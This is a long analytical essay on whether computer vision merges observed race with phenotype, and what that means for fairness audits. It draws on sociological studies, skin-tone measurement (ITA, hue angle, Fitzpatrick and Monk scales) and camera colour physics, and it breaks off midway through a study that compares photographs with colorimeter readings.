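# Why computer vision merges observed race with phenotype, and what follows for fairness audits

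## The dimensions of race and how an image system works

Computer vision software analyzes photographs and video. It can find a face in a picture, compare it with another face, or sort it into a category such as "adult" or "female". A fairness audit measures whether the software makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Auditors often group people by race, so they need a way to decide who belongs in which group. Sociologists distinguish several ways, and the same person can fall into different groups depending on which one the auditors use.

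Sociologist Wendy Roth's *Race Migrations* (2012) describes Raquel, an assistant principal at a New York high school who moved there from the Dominican Republic as a young adolescent. Raquel has pale skin, straight black hair and a mostly European look, and Roth thinks many New Yorkers would take her for White at first glance. Raquel says she is Black. She decided this in a college sociology class, where the textbook listed three races and she concluded that her hair texture and some of her features ruled out White. The Society Pages' *creating a latino race*, an essay on interviews with Dominicans and Puerto Ricans, describes the opposite mismatch in Carla, a Dominican lawyer. Carla is very light by Dominican standards and thinks her identity card recorded her as White. As a student in the United States, she called campus security for an escort home and described herself as White and her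 friend as Black. The friend, who had lived in the country longer, laughed and asked whether she really thought she was White.

### Six dimensions under one word

Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguished six dimensions, each a separate variable that goes by the name of race. Racial identity is the answer a person gives to an open question. Self-classified race is the box the person ticks on a form, so it depends on which boxes the form has. Observed race is the race other people take the person to be. It is appearance-based when the observer judges from looks alone, as from a photograph, and interaction-based when the judgment follows contact that reveals an accent, a language or a surname. Reflected race is the race the person believes others take them to be, which may differ from observed race. Phenotype is the person's physical features, such as skin colour, hair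 texture and the shape of the eyes, nose and lips. Ancestry is descent, which researchers measure with self-reports or genetic tests, according to *Color disparities in cognitive aging among Puerto Ricans on the archipelago*, a health study that follows Roth's scheme.

People draw some of these distinctions without learning them from sociology. In *Why Some Black Puerto Ricans Choose ‘White’ on the Census*, Alford (2020) quotes José Luis Elicier-Pizarro, a music teacher in Puerto Rico with dark brown skin, as saying, "For visual reasons, yes, I consider myself black." He added that he considers himself Puerto Rican for reasons of identity.

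Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, brought Roth's scheme to researchers who study algorithmic fairness. Their version of Roth's table, condensed here, pairs each dimension with a usual way of measuring it and the outcomes it may suit. They left out ancestry, noting that geneticists and sociologists of science have criticised using "race" to mean ancestry.

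| Dimension | Usual measurement | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open-ended question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks, attitudes, choice of where to live |
| Self-classified race | Closed question with set options, as on a census | Demographic change, vital statistics, rates of disease |
| Observed race, appearance-based | Interviewer classifies the person on first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
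| Observed race, interaction-based | Interviewer classifies the person after talking to them | Discrimination at work, in housing, or over language and accent |
| Reflected race | A question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Usually an interviewer's rating; also features such as skin colour, hair, nose, lips and eye colour | Discrimination, economic disparities, residential segregation, criminal justice, health care |

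The pairings mostly depend on what the person who treats someone differently knows about them. A police officer deciding whether to stop a pedestrian has seen a face and clothes. A letting agent on the telephone has heard a voice and perhaps a surname. Voting has more to do with how people think of themselves, which no observer can see.

The evidence for choosing a measure this way is less clear than a table suggests. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) tested 29 ways of coding the four measures of race in a long-running US survey, comparing how well each accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline. The best measure varied with the outcome, gender and the statistic used to judge fit, although the results suggested that including observed race is useful when an analysis combines several measures. The measure recommended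 by the survey's own guide performed consistently badly. It comes from a screening interview that combined the interviewer's impression with the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, and in which interviewers were told to record people of Filipino descent as Hispanic.

Official records have similar problems and often carry no warning about them. Until 1960, US census takers decided people's race. The census then began asking people to classify themselves, so figures under the same heading switched from observed race to self-classified race. Police data can be worse. In a well-known dispute in algorithmic fairness, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, gave high scores to Black and White defendants at different rates. One of the reporters later told Hanna and colleagues that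 he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

### How far the dimensions come apart

The distinctions between these dimensions matter because the dimensions often disagree, as they do for Latinos in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the racial identity of Latinos* (2021) reports a survey that asked the same Latino adults four questions. On a closed question in the Census Bureau's format of the time, 58% marked their race as White. Only 17% thought that people walking past them on the street would call them White, and 9% described themselves as White in their own words. On a ten-colour scale, 80% matched their skin to one of the four lightest colours.

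Some of that spread comes from the wording. The street question offered "Hispanic or Latino" as an option, and 70% chose it. The race question did not, because the census format treated it as an ethnicity. Answers about even a single dimension of race can shift when the form changes. In the 2020 census, which for the first time invited people of every race to write in their origins, 20% of Hispanics selected White. Pew Research Center suggests the new wording is a likely reason that figure differs from its own 58%. The street question also measures reflected race, because it records how respondents think passers-by see them, not how passers-by actually do.

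Still, wording is unlikely to explain the answers on skin colour. Of the respondents who thought strangers would see them as White, 95% chose one of the four lightest colours, but so did 79% of those who thought strangers would see them as Latino. These percentages imply that only about one in five of those who chose these colours expected strangers to see them as White.

Observed race and phenotype also differ in form. An observer records race by picking a category from a short list, whereas most physical features, such as skin colour, nose and lip shape, and hair curl, vary continuously. A researcher can divide such a feature into groups, as Pew Research Center did by calling the four lightest skin colours "lighter" and the other six "darker", but the researcher chooses the dividing line and could have put it elsewhere. Two people on either side of it may look almost the same. Racial categories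 have boundaries too, but observers take those from the society they live in.

Those boundaries vary by country. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed the same photographs of faces to students in Japan, Sweden and the United States and asked them to choose among six categories. For faces of people who call themselves Black, the students' choice matched the self-report 55% of the time in Japan, 78% in Sweden and 81% in the United States. For Latino faces the figures were 33%, 47% and 52%, and the Swedish students classified 42% of those faces as Middle Eastern. For White faces, matches were above 90% in all three countries. The study analysed only 80 students, but a random set of faces would probably have produced more disagreement, since the researchers had picked photographs on which earlier raters' judgements agreed with the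 self-report. The students also rated each face's skin colour from memory, and these ratings differed by country as well, so human raters measure phenotype imperfectly too.

Within one country, agreement between observed and self-reported race varies by group. In a US health survey cited in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, observers agreed with the self-reports of 98% of White participants and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Island participants. An audit that compares only Black and White people could swap one measure for the other and see little change, but an audit that covers more groups could not count on that.

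Observers also use cues unrelated to the face. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), at least two observers estimated the race of each patient in 1,919 orthodontic records. They agreed most often that the patient's name was an important cue, especially for Asian and Hispanic Americans. A retired garment worker quoted by The Society Pages describes dark-skinned Puerto Ricans who quickly answer in Spanish when a neighbour in the elevator takes them for Black Americans and speaks English. This usually changes the neighbour's mind. The person's phenotype and appearance-based observed race stay the same, and only the interaction-based observed race changes.

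### From pixels to a decision

An image system starts from a photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of small squares called pixels. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of a face 112 pixels wide and 112 high therefore contains 37,632 numbers, which are the system's input.

A model turns the input into a more useful output. In current systems, the model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They run an image through the model, compare the output with the image's label, which is the right answer they already have, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the next output closer to it. After enough rounds with enough images, the model also gives usable outputs for photographs outside the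 training set. The labels may come from annotators (people paid or recruited to label images), from the people in the photographs, or from records of which photographs show the same person.

The next step depends on the task. In face classification, the model produces a score for each category on a fixed list, and the system returns the category with the highest score. For example, a race classifier might give a face 0.6 for White, 0.3 for Latino and 0.1 for Asian, and return White. It cannot return a category that its developers left off the list.

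Face recognition answers a different question: are these the same person? Here the model turns each face into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, an embedding. Training adjusts the weights so that two photographs of one person yield similar embeddings and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings *u* and *v*. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

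*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. If *s* reaches a threshold that the operator has set, the system reports a match. A phone does this when its owner looks at it, and a police search does it many times over, comparing one photograph with a whole database. The labels in training are identities, so developers can build a face recognition system without giving it a single race label.

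### Counting the errors

A recognition system can make two kinds of error, which testers count separately. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system reports as the same person. If it reports 10 matches among 10,000 such pairs of photographs, the rate is 0.1%. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system fails to match. If it misses 20 of 1,000 such pairs, the rate is 2%. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match locks the owner out. In a police search, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

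A classifier makes an error when its output differs from the label, so whether an output counts as an error depends on where the label came from. If a classifier returns White for a photograph of Raquel, the output is wrong when the label records what she says about herself, but right when the label records what a New Yorker would probably think at first glance.

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting error rates separately for each group. In the earlier example of 1,000 same-person pairs with 20 failures, suppose 900 pairs come from group A and 100 from group B. If 9 of the failures fall in group A and 11 in group B, the false non-match rate is 1% for A and 11% for B, a gap that is not visible in the overall rate of 2%. Hanna and colleagues regard this analysis as descriptive, unlike fairness metrics that require some rate to be equal across groups. They add that its results depend heavily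 on the categories and measurements of race it uses.

The grouping variable is the attribute that sorts people into A and B. Raquel's photographs would go into the Black group if the auditor used her own account of her race, probably into the White group if annotators judged her picture, and into the lighter-skinned group if the auditor sorted by skin colour. If the system failed to match two photographs of her, the same error would raise a different group's error rate in each case.

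In Raquel's case, the annotators' judgement and her physical features are separate things to measure. But Hanna and colleagues claim in a footnote that, for a computer vision system, appearance-based observed race and phenotype become one dimension.

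## The argument for the merger, tested premise by premise

Hanna and colleagues make the claim in a single sentence, in the third footnote of their paper. They write that appearance-based observed race and phenotype are "in a sense" collapsed for computer vision systems, because such a system "can only 'see' the objective and phenotypical". The footnote is attached to a passage about how the two dimensions differ.

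Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Appearance-based observed race rests on characteristics that an observer can readily see.
2. Phenotype is the set of those visible characteristics.
3. An image system has only the image. It cannot talk to the person or ask which box they tick on a form.
4. So, for an image system, nothing separates the two.

Most of this is hard to dispute. A camera doesn't record an accent, and a photograph of Raquel doesn't show what she concluded in her sociology class. But the step that equates phenotype with everything visible is doubtful. Besides skin, hair and facial features, a photograph usually shows other things, such as a collar, a haircut, earrings or part of a room.

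Even so, the argument has considerable force. A person's race can differ from one dimension to another largely because different people know different things about them, such as their accent or surname. A photograph removes this information, so the annotator who labels it and the software that later analyses it both have only the picture. If annotators mostly agree with one another and decide by skin, hair and facial features, their label is close to a summary of those features, and someone who had already measured the features would learn almost nothing new from it.

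### Input, model and audit

The sentence in the footnote could mean three things. It could be a claim about the input, that an image system receives a person's appearance and no other evidence of race. It could be a claim about the model, that the software computes the same thing when it sorts faces by race as when it sorts them by physical features, so a race classifier is a phenotype classifier. Or it could be a claim about audits, that an auditor can divide people by observed race or by phenotype and expect the same groups.

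The claim about input does not imply the others, because different quantities can be estimated from the same input. For example, software can estimate both age and sex from one photograph of a face, although they are separate dimensions. Auditors are less constrained than the software because they are not limited to the image. They can ask the people in the photographs how they classify themselves, hire annotators, or measure skin with an instrument.

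Hanna and colleagues probably meant the input, since their reason is about what a system can "see". Elsewhere they write that observed race depends on the interviewer or annotator doing the observing. For image datasets labelled by outsiders, they ask researchers to avoid reducing race to phenotype and to tell readers which categories are phenotypic and which are racial. They would be unlikely to give that advice if they thought race and phenotype were interchangeable in labelling or in audits. But a reader who sees only the footnote could easily take it to cover the model and the audit as well, so all three versions are worth testing.

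### When observed race adds nothing to phenotype

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let *O* be the race that an observer records for a photograph, and write

*O* = *g*(*P*, *C*, *S*).

Here *P* is the phenotype of the person in the picture. *C* is everything else visible, such as clothes, haircut, jewellery and background. *S* is the observer's category scheme, meaning the categories available and where the observer draws the lines between them. The function *g* is whatever process leads from these to an answer.

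Two photographs of people with exactly the same phenotype can differ in recorded race only if the context or the category scheme differs. If context has no effect on the recorded race and every observer uses the same scheme, the formula reduces to *O* = *g*(*P*), and anyone who knows the phenotype knows the recorded race. If either condition fails, some pairs of photographs will have the same phenotype and different labels, unless everyone with a given phenotype wears the same clothes and meets the same observers, which is not true of any real population. This half of the merger therefore requires *H*(*O* | *P*) to be zero, where *H*(*O* | *P*) is the information-theory notation for the uncertainty about *O* that remains for someone who knows *P*.

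The merger also requires that phenotype can be recovered from the label, which fails even under ideal conditions. Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, had students code photographs from a dating site. Her coding form had ten skin colours, three nose shapes, three lip shapes and five hair types, or 10 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 450 possible combinations. It had only five race categories, including "other". If every combination goes into some category, at least one category must contain 90 or more of them. Knowing that a coder chose "Latino" therefore leaves many possible faces. At best, observed race is a coarse summary of phenotype, as "tall" is of height.

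Whether it is at least that remains open, and the answer depends on how much people's judgements of photographs respond to context and how much the category scheme varies. Researchers can measure both.

### What coders saw in dating photographs

Feliciano's study is the most useful evidence here because her coders worked from pictures alone, much as annotators of image datasets do. She analyzed 4,676 Match.com profiles from the spring of 2011. The daters lived near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York and described themselves as White, Black or Latino, or as a combination that included one of these. Twenty-nine undergraduates at a Californian university coded the photographs and were told to ignore the rest of the profile. At least seven students coded each profile. Feliciano assigned a dater to a racial category when at least 60% of the coders chose it, and otherwise called the case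 ambiguous.

The results seem to support the merger strongly. After adjustment for other features, age, gender, photo quality and the make-up of the coding panel, daters with dark skin were 76 percentage points more likely than those with light skin to be seen as Black by most coders. Daters with medium skin were 34 points less likely than those with light skin to be seen as White, and 24 points more likely to be seen as Latino. When Feliciano first divided the daters into three equal groups by skin colour, coders had seen nobody in the darkest third as White and nobody in the lightest third as Black. She had to widen the light and dark groups before she could run the analysis, and she says this makes the 76-point figure an underestimate.

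Skin colour also explained many of the cases where coders disagreed with how daters described themselves. For people who identified as both Black and Latino, the model predicted a 76% chance that coders would see them as only Black. For those with medium skin, that chance was 8% after controlling for lips, nose, hair and build. Coders tended to agree with each other about people who claimed a single race. On average, 97% of them classified a self-identified Black dater as Black, 92% classified a self-identified White dater as White, and 80% classified a self-identified Latino dater as Latino.

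However, the same students judged race and skin colour from the same photograph at the same sitting. Feliciano acknowledges that a coder who sees someone as Black may rate that person's skin as darker for that reason. She got similar results when she looked only at profiles coded by particular racial groups, but this check could not detect a habit that coders of every race shared. Separate coders for race and skin colour, or instrument readings of skin colour, would have been a better test. The 76 points therefore measure how closely the same coders' judgements of race and skin colour go together, and the link between actual skin colour and judged race could be weaker.

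Skin colour is also only one part of phenotype, and coders used other features too. Nose shape made no detectable difference, but full lips raised the probability of being labelled Black by 11 percentage points compared with lips whose shape the coders had not agreed on. For daters with light skin, full lips and kinky or braided hair, Feliciano's model predicted that coders would label 74% ambiguous or "other", 15% Black, 11% Latino and none White. For dark-skinned daters with thin lips and straight hair, it predicted about half Black, 28% Latino and 22% ambiguous or "other". These results are consistent with the merger if phenotype means the whole set of features, but they count against using skin colour alone to represent phenotype.

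The answers varied with who was coding, which is harder to reconcile with the merger. The model predicted 34% White and 20% Latino for an all-female panel, and 18% White and 45% Latino for an all-male one. As the share of Black coders rose from zero to 60%, the probability of an ambiguous or "other" result rose from 8% to 19%. These sizes deserve little trust. Only five coders were men and every profile had at least seven coders, so no profile can have had an all-male panel, and the figures for one are extrapolations. Feliciano also had few Black coders. But the direction matters more here, because a panel's make-up doesn't change the daters' faces or clothes. The probability of a Black result barely changed with the coders' gender or race, so the instability is mostly in how coders distinguished White, Latino and mixed.

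### Clothes, haircuts and social standing

Feliciano notes that her coders may have relied on clothing and other signs of how the daters presented themselves, but she could not separate those from the faces. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) separated clothing from faces experimentally. They generated 16 faces on a computer and morphed each in 13 steps from White to Black. They attached either business clothes or a janitor's uniform, and asked 34 students to press a key for White or Black as quickly and accurately as they could. Half the faces wore each kind of clothing, and the researchers swapped the outfits between participants, so the clothes were the only systematic difference.

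The janitor's uniform made a "Black" answer more likely and business clothes made a "White" answer more likely, but the effect was small. In the statistical model, going from the Whitest to the Blackest version of a face added 13.47 to the log-odds of a "Black" answer, while going from business clothes to the uniform added 0.18, about as much as one-sixth of a morphing step. For a face near the middle of the range, that raises the probability of a "Black" answer by about four percentage points. For a face near either end, it would hardly ever change the answer.

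A second experiment, in which 21 students answered by moving a computer mouse, gave a similar result. Even when the clothes did not change the answer, they affected the cursor's path. When a student classified a face in a janitor's uniform as White, the cursor drifted a little further towards "Black" than when the same answer fitted the clothes. In both experiments, the clothes had a stronger effect for more ambiguous faces. The participants were students, mostly White, who had only two categories to choose from, and the researchers could not be sure whether the cause was social status or something associated with it, such as assumptions about pay. But context does affect the judgement, mainly for people whose faces are near a boundary between categories.

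Face software often works on a tight crop that leaves out the collar, but hair is harder to crop away. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) describes an experiment by MacLin and Malpass in which changing the hairstyle on a racially ambiguous face shifted how people classified it. People were more likely to classify the face as Black when it had a stereotypically Black hairstyle than when it had a stereotypically Latino one. They also thought its skin was darker, although the skin was unchanged. Hair texture is part of phenotype, but a hairstyle is partly a choice, which the person can change.

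Saperstein and Penner's own study made a much larger claim, that falls in social status were one reason people's recorded race changed. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. In nearly every round until 1998, interviewers recorded each respondent's race as black, white or other. One respondent in five changed category at least once. About 6% of the classifications differed from those of the previous round, compared with 0.27% for gender, which the same interviewers recorded at the same point, so simple recording errors are unlikely to explain most of the changes. People who had lost a job or been to prison, for instance, were more likely to be recorded as black afterwards, regardless of their earlier classification.

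This is weaker evidence about photographs than it may seem, because the interviewers recorded interaction-based observed race. They filled in the respondent's race at the end of the conversation, after hearing about income, jobs and marriages, which gave them information that an annotator with a photograph doesn't have.

The survey evidence for this explanation is also disputed. Hannon and DeFina (2015), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, reanalysed the survey and argued that only comparisons of each person with themselves over time could answer the question. They called those results "extremely fragile", and found that respondents interviewed in jail or prison were no more likely to be classified as black. *Still Searching for a True Race?* (Saperstein and Penner, 2016), a reply to two later critiques, including one by Hannon, DeFina and Kramer, presented comparisons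 of this kind for a range of groups. Across the whole sample, long-term unemployment raised the probability that an interviewer would put "black" by about 0.2 percentage points. Poverty was associated with slightly more "white" classifications, but the association was not statistically significant. Saperstein and Penner regard the overall pattern as support for their thesis and say that most of the models had too little data to detect effects reliably. Classifications do change, but the survey does not establish that status causes many of the changes. Freeman and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of causation, and the effect they found is small.

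Older records have one advantage over both, because different officials judged skin colour and race. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Adukia and others that linked the 1870 US census to the records of a savings bank for freed slaves, which noted customers' complexions. Among people the bank described as light brown, census takers were more likely to classify wealthier or literate people as White or "Mulatto", the census's word for people of mixed African and European descent. The census takers went from door to door and could see people's houses as well as their faces, so the context here is much broader than what a portrait contains.

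### Where the categories come from

The category scheme separates human observers from machines because it cannot be found in the picture. Clothes and hairstyles are visible to both, so they do not create this difference.

A person's recorded race can change because the categories change, even if their appearance does not. Saperstein and Penner note that the US census could have recorded one person as "Hindu" in 1920, "White" in 1940, "Other" in 1960 and "Asian" in 1980. Every US census from 1850 to 1920 except one asked census takers to separate "Mulatto" from "Black", and Abramitzky and colleagues show that census takers relied largely on appearance. If one parent was Black and the other Mulatto, a rule based on ancestry would have made all the children Mulatto, but census takers recorded between 34% and 53% of such children as Black. By 1930 the Mulatto category was gone, and people recorded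 under it in 1920 were presumably recorded as Black, whatever they looked like, unless they passed as White.

The survey of young Americans supports the same conclusion. Of the respondents who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, 87% received at least one classification that differed from their usual one, compared with 8% of the rest. The interviewers had no Latino category, only black, white and other, so for many of these respondents each new interviewer had to choose the best of several poor fits. In a critique described by the Russell Sage Foundation, Alba, Lindeman and Insolera question how fluid race really is. As Saperstein and Penner report it, part of their case is that a more suitable set of categories would remove much of the instability. Saperstein and Penner doubt this, replying that a Latino category might settle some people's classifications and unsettle others', since its borders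 with White, Black and Asian are unclear too. Feliciano's results partly support both sides. Her coders had a Latino category and used it for most of the self-identified Latinos, but they agreed about them less than they did about Black or White daters. On either view, the list of categories affects how the same face is classified.

How observers classify people also depends on more than the categories on the form. Feliciano's coders could choose "other" and write in a mixture, which is what they most often wrote when they chose it, but they still saw 59% of the daters who identified as both Black and White as only Black. Under the old American "one-drop rule", anyone with known African ancestry counted as Black, however light their skin. Feliciano suggests that something closer to a "dark-skin rule" now operates when people judge by looks alone, because her coders tended to put lighter-skinned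 people with some Black identity in the mixed or ambiguous group. If she is right, who counts as Black has changed within the United States, even though the word has stayed the same. The boundary between categories also varies between countries, since the students in Japan, Sweden and the United States described in section one sorted identical photographs differently.

### Skin tone is in the eye of the rater too

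Phenotype is less objective than the argument has so far assumed. Hanna and colleagues define it as a set of objective characteristics, but their table lists classification by an interviewer as the usual way to measure it, and interviewers do not agree about skin colour. Hannon and DeFina, in *Just Skin Deep?*, examined a rating scale with a professionally designed colour guide meant to keep interviewers consistent. Black respondents were still about three times as likely to get a "dark" rating from a White interviewer as from a Black one. Abramitzky and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hill, with data from the early 1990s, that also found White interviewers described Black respondents' skin as darker than Black interviewers did.

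Feliciano looked for the same pattern and did not find it. She suggests this may be because her coders did not know how the daters identified, whereas coders in earlier studies did. If so, part of the difference between interviewers comes from what they believe about the person's race. A photograph without a caption would reduce that difference but not remove it, because a haircut alone can make the same skin look darker.

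Race and skin tone can't be merged on the grounds that both are opinions of people looking at faces, because the two opinions respond to different things. In *Shining a Light on Race*, Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn (2020) describe an earlier experiment in which the race of the surrounding faces changed how light or dark the skin of a central face looked, but not how racially typical the face seemed. They warn that the pictures had no consistent source of light, which may have led viewers to discount skin and go by the shape of the features. That would help to explain why skin mattered so much less there than in Feliciano's dating photographs. Even with that caveat, the experiment changed one judgment without changing the other.

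When the same people rate both observed race and phenotype, each judgement influences the other, so the two measures will agree more than the underlying quantities do. An apparent merger in a dataset may therefore be partly an effect of how its makers collected the ratings.

### How much of the claim survives

The merger fails as a claim about audits, because sorting people by skin colour and sorting them by the coders' racial categories produce different groups. An audit by skin colour would put all of Feliciano's daters with light skin, full lips and kinky or braided hair in the lighter group, together with most of the White daters. An audit by the coders' categories would put most of them under mixed or other and, by her model's prediction, none under White. Daters with dark skin, thin lips and straight hair would all be in the darker group in the first audit but spread over three categories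 in the second. Adding lips and hair to the measure of phenotype would narrow the mismatch but could not eliminate it, because the racial groups would still depend on who the annotators were and which categories they had.

As a claim about models, it is true in a limited way of one kind of system. When developers train a race classifier on annotators' labels, the model learns the annotators' category scheme and applies it to every face, which holds *S* fixed. If the developers also crop the pictures tightly, little of *C* is left, and the output is close to a function of phenotype alone. Someone with a complete description of the face could then predict the label, but could not reconstruct the face from the label. This function is specific to the model, because the same photographs would have produced a different classifier if the annotators had been students in Sweden rather than the United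 States. A face recognition model trained only on identities gets no racial scheme from its labels, and researchers need experiments to find out whether its embeddings follow racial categories, particular features or neither.

The claim about input holds up best, provided that "appearance" replaces "phenotype". An image system has only what is in the image, which includes clothes and hairstyles and, in some kinds of image, traces of race that no human observer can see. The image does not include phenotype as such, because the pixel values that represent a person's skin also depend on the lighting and the camera settings.

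## What a camera records of a person's phenotype

A camera measures the light that reaches its sensor, and skin is only one of the things that affect that light. Hanna and colleagues called what an image system records "objective", which is right in one sense, because a camera doesn't classify people by race and two identical cameras side by side would record almost the same numbers.

### From light to pixel values

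Sunlight and lamplight are mixtures of wavelengths. Skin absorbs part of the mixture, mainly through melanin and blood, and sends the rest back. The share it sends back at each wavelength is its reflectance, which is the physical property closest to what people mean by skin colour. A camera sensor then responds to the returning light in three channels: red, green and blue. The standard formula, as in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026), multiplies three quantities at every wavelength λ and adds up the results:

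*p*ₖ = ∫ *E*(λ) *R*(λ) *Q*ₖ(λ) dλ.

Here *p*ₖ is the response in channel *k*, *Q*ₖ is the sensitivity of that channel, *E* is the strength of the light, and *R* is the reflectance of the surface, the only one of these that is a property of the person.

Skin also reflects some light straight off its surface without colouring it, which is why a damp forehead has white patches in a flash photograph. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) uses a fuller model with a second term for this light. Both terms depend on the viewing angle, the direction of the light and the way the surface faces, so a cheek turned towards a window gives higher values than the other cheek, although the skin is the same.

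The camera then changes these values. Its exposure settings make the whole picture lighter or darker, and its processor estimates the colour of the light and tries to remove it, so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow bulb. This estimate can fail because, as *SAFE* (2026) points out, a white light on a red surface produces the same observation as a red light on a white surface. Other colours in the scene usually help the processor distinguish such cases, so the problem is worst when the scene has nearly one colour. A face that fills the frame leaves few other colours for comparison.

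### Dark skin in bright light, light skin in dim light

Brightness is ambiguous in the same way. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) treats each pixel as the product of albedo, which is the skin's own colour, and shading, which is the light falling on it. If the light has a strength of 90 and the skin reflects 20% of it, the camera receives 18. The camera also receives 18 if the light has a strength of 30 and the skin reflects 60%. Any increase in the light can cancel a matching decrease in the albedo, so infinitely many pairs of light and albedo fit one picture.

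Software that estimates skin colour from a single photograph needs an assumption about which skin colours or lighting conditions are more likely. Researchers built the most widely used statistical model of facial appearance using data from 200 White people. Programs that rely on a model like this tend to mistake dark skin for light skin in dim light. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving their program the whole scene as well as the face, because a wall or a second person in the picture provides evidence about the light that a tight crop would remove.

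People handle the same ambiguity fairly well. According to the research reviewed in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026), surface colours look quite stable to people when the lighting changes, although they are poor at judging the lighting itself. This stability may give annotators an advantage over a program that averages pixels.

### Lightness, typology angle and hue

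Researchers who measure skin colour usually convert red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space designed to follow human perception. Its *L\** coordinate is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, while *a\** runs from green to red and *b\** from blue to yellow. Many studies measure skin tone by *L\** alone.

Others use the individual typology angle, which combines lightness with yellowness:

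ITA = arctan((*L\** − 50) / *b\**) × 180/π.

A higher angle means lighter skin. For a face with *L\** = 65 and *b\** = 15, the angle is 45°. If *L\** is 20 units lower in a second photograph of that face and *b\** is the same, the angle falls to about −18°. A common dividing line between light and dark skin is 28°, so the same person would move from the light group to the dark group.

Feng and colleagues used this angle to score programs on realistic computer-generated scenes made from scans of real heads whose skin colour they knew. Four of the six existing programs they tested made their largest errors on the darkest skin. One of these was wrong by an average of 9° for the lightest of six skin types and 70° for the darkest. Another program did far worse on light skin. Their own program's errors were 12° for the lightest type and 18° for the darkest.

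The typology angle ignores *a\**, so it misses how red the skin is. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, proposed measuring lightness together with a hue angle,

*h\** = arctan(*b\** / *a\**),

which for skin runs from red at low values to yellow at high ones. They counted faces as light above *L\** = 60 and as yellow above *h\** = 55°. In two widely used collections of face photographs, light and reddish faces made up 47% and 53% of the images, and dark and yellowish faces only 6% and 5%.

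Skin hue also affected how software behaved. Twitter once used a program to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. When Thong and colleagues gave it pictures containing two faces, it favoured lighter skin over darker and, to a similar degree, redder skin over yellower. They also edited photographs to make the skin redder without making it lighter, and the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on people who were not smiling fell from 81% to 70%. An audit that measured only lightness would have missed these effects of hue. The editing sometimes changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze, but the researchers reduced this problem by comparing the edited pictures with unedited ones that had passed through the same image generator.

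Thong and colleagues say they measure apparent skin colour, meaning the skin's colour in the image. In a photograph from the internet, a high or low hue angle may come from the person's skin, a warm lamp or the camera's colour correction.

### What the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales measure

For several years auditors mostly used the Fitzpatrick scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light when treating skin disorders in White patients. It had four types, and he added two for darker skin in 1988 (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*). The types describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns.

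In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru adapted the Fitzpatrick scale to label face photographs in *Gender Shades*, their audit of software that classifies gender, and many researchers followed them. But an annotator cannot tell from a portrait how someone tans. Howard and colleagues argue that labels made this way are not Fitzpatrick types, though they may measure something else.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a newer scale for describing how skin looks. Annotators choose the closest of ten tones, shown as a row of coloured patches or shaded spheres. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote with Google researchers, presents ten tones as a compromise. Six types leave too little room for darker skin, while annotators may not be able to tell apart the 36 shades on an older chart.

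The Monk scale suits its purpose better, but its colours are not measurements of skin. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, note that nobody has published how Monk chose them. They asked people to pick their own tone from the scale, then measured their skin, and found that the five lightest patches poorly matched the people who chose them. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) objects that the scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting. Cook and colleagues used 2,517 instrument readings to build an alternative with ten shades evenly spaced in lightness. People who used it chose colours closer to their measured skin.

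### One person's photographs against an instrument

Howard and colleagues, at a laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security, tested how well skin lightness can be estimated from photographs. Of their 345 volunteers, 181 described themselves as Black and 164 as White. The researchers measured both of each volunteer's cheekbones with a colormeter, a handheld instrument that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps, so room lighting doesn't affect the reading. They compared the readings with photographs of the same people, some taken that day on nine devices and others on visits during the previous five years. All the photographs came from one site with steady office lighting, which should have made skin lightness easier to estimate than it would be from internet pictures.

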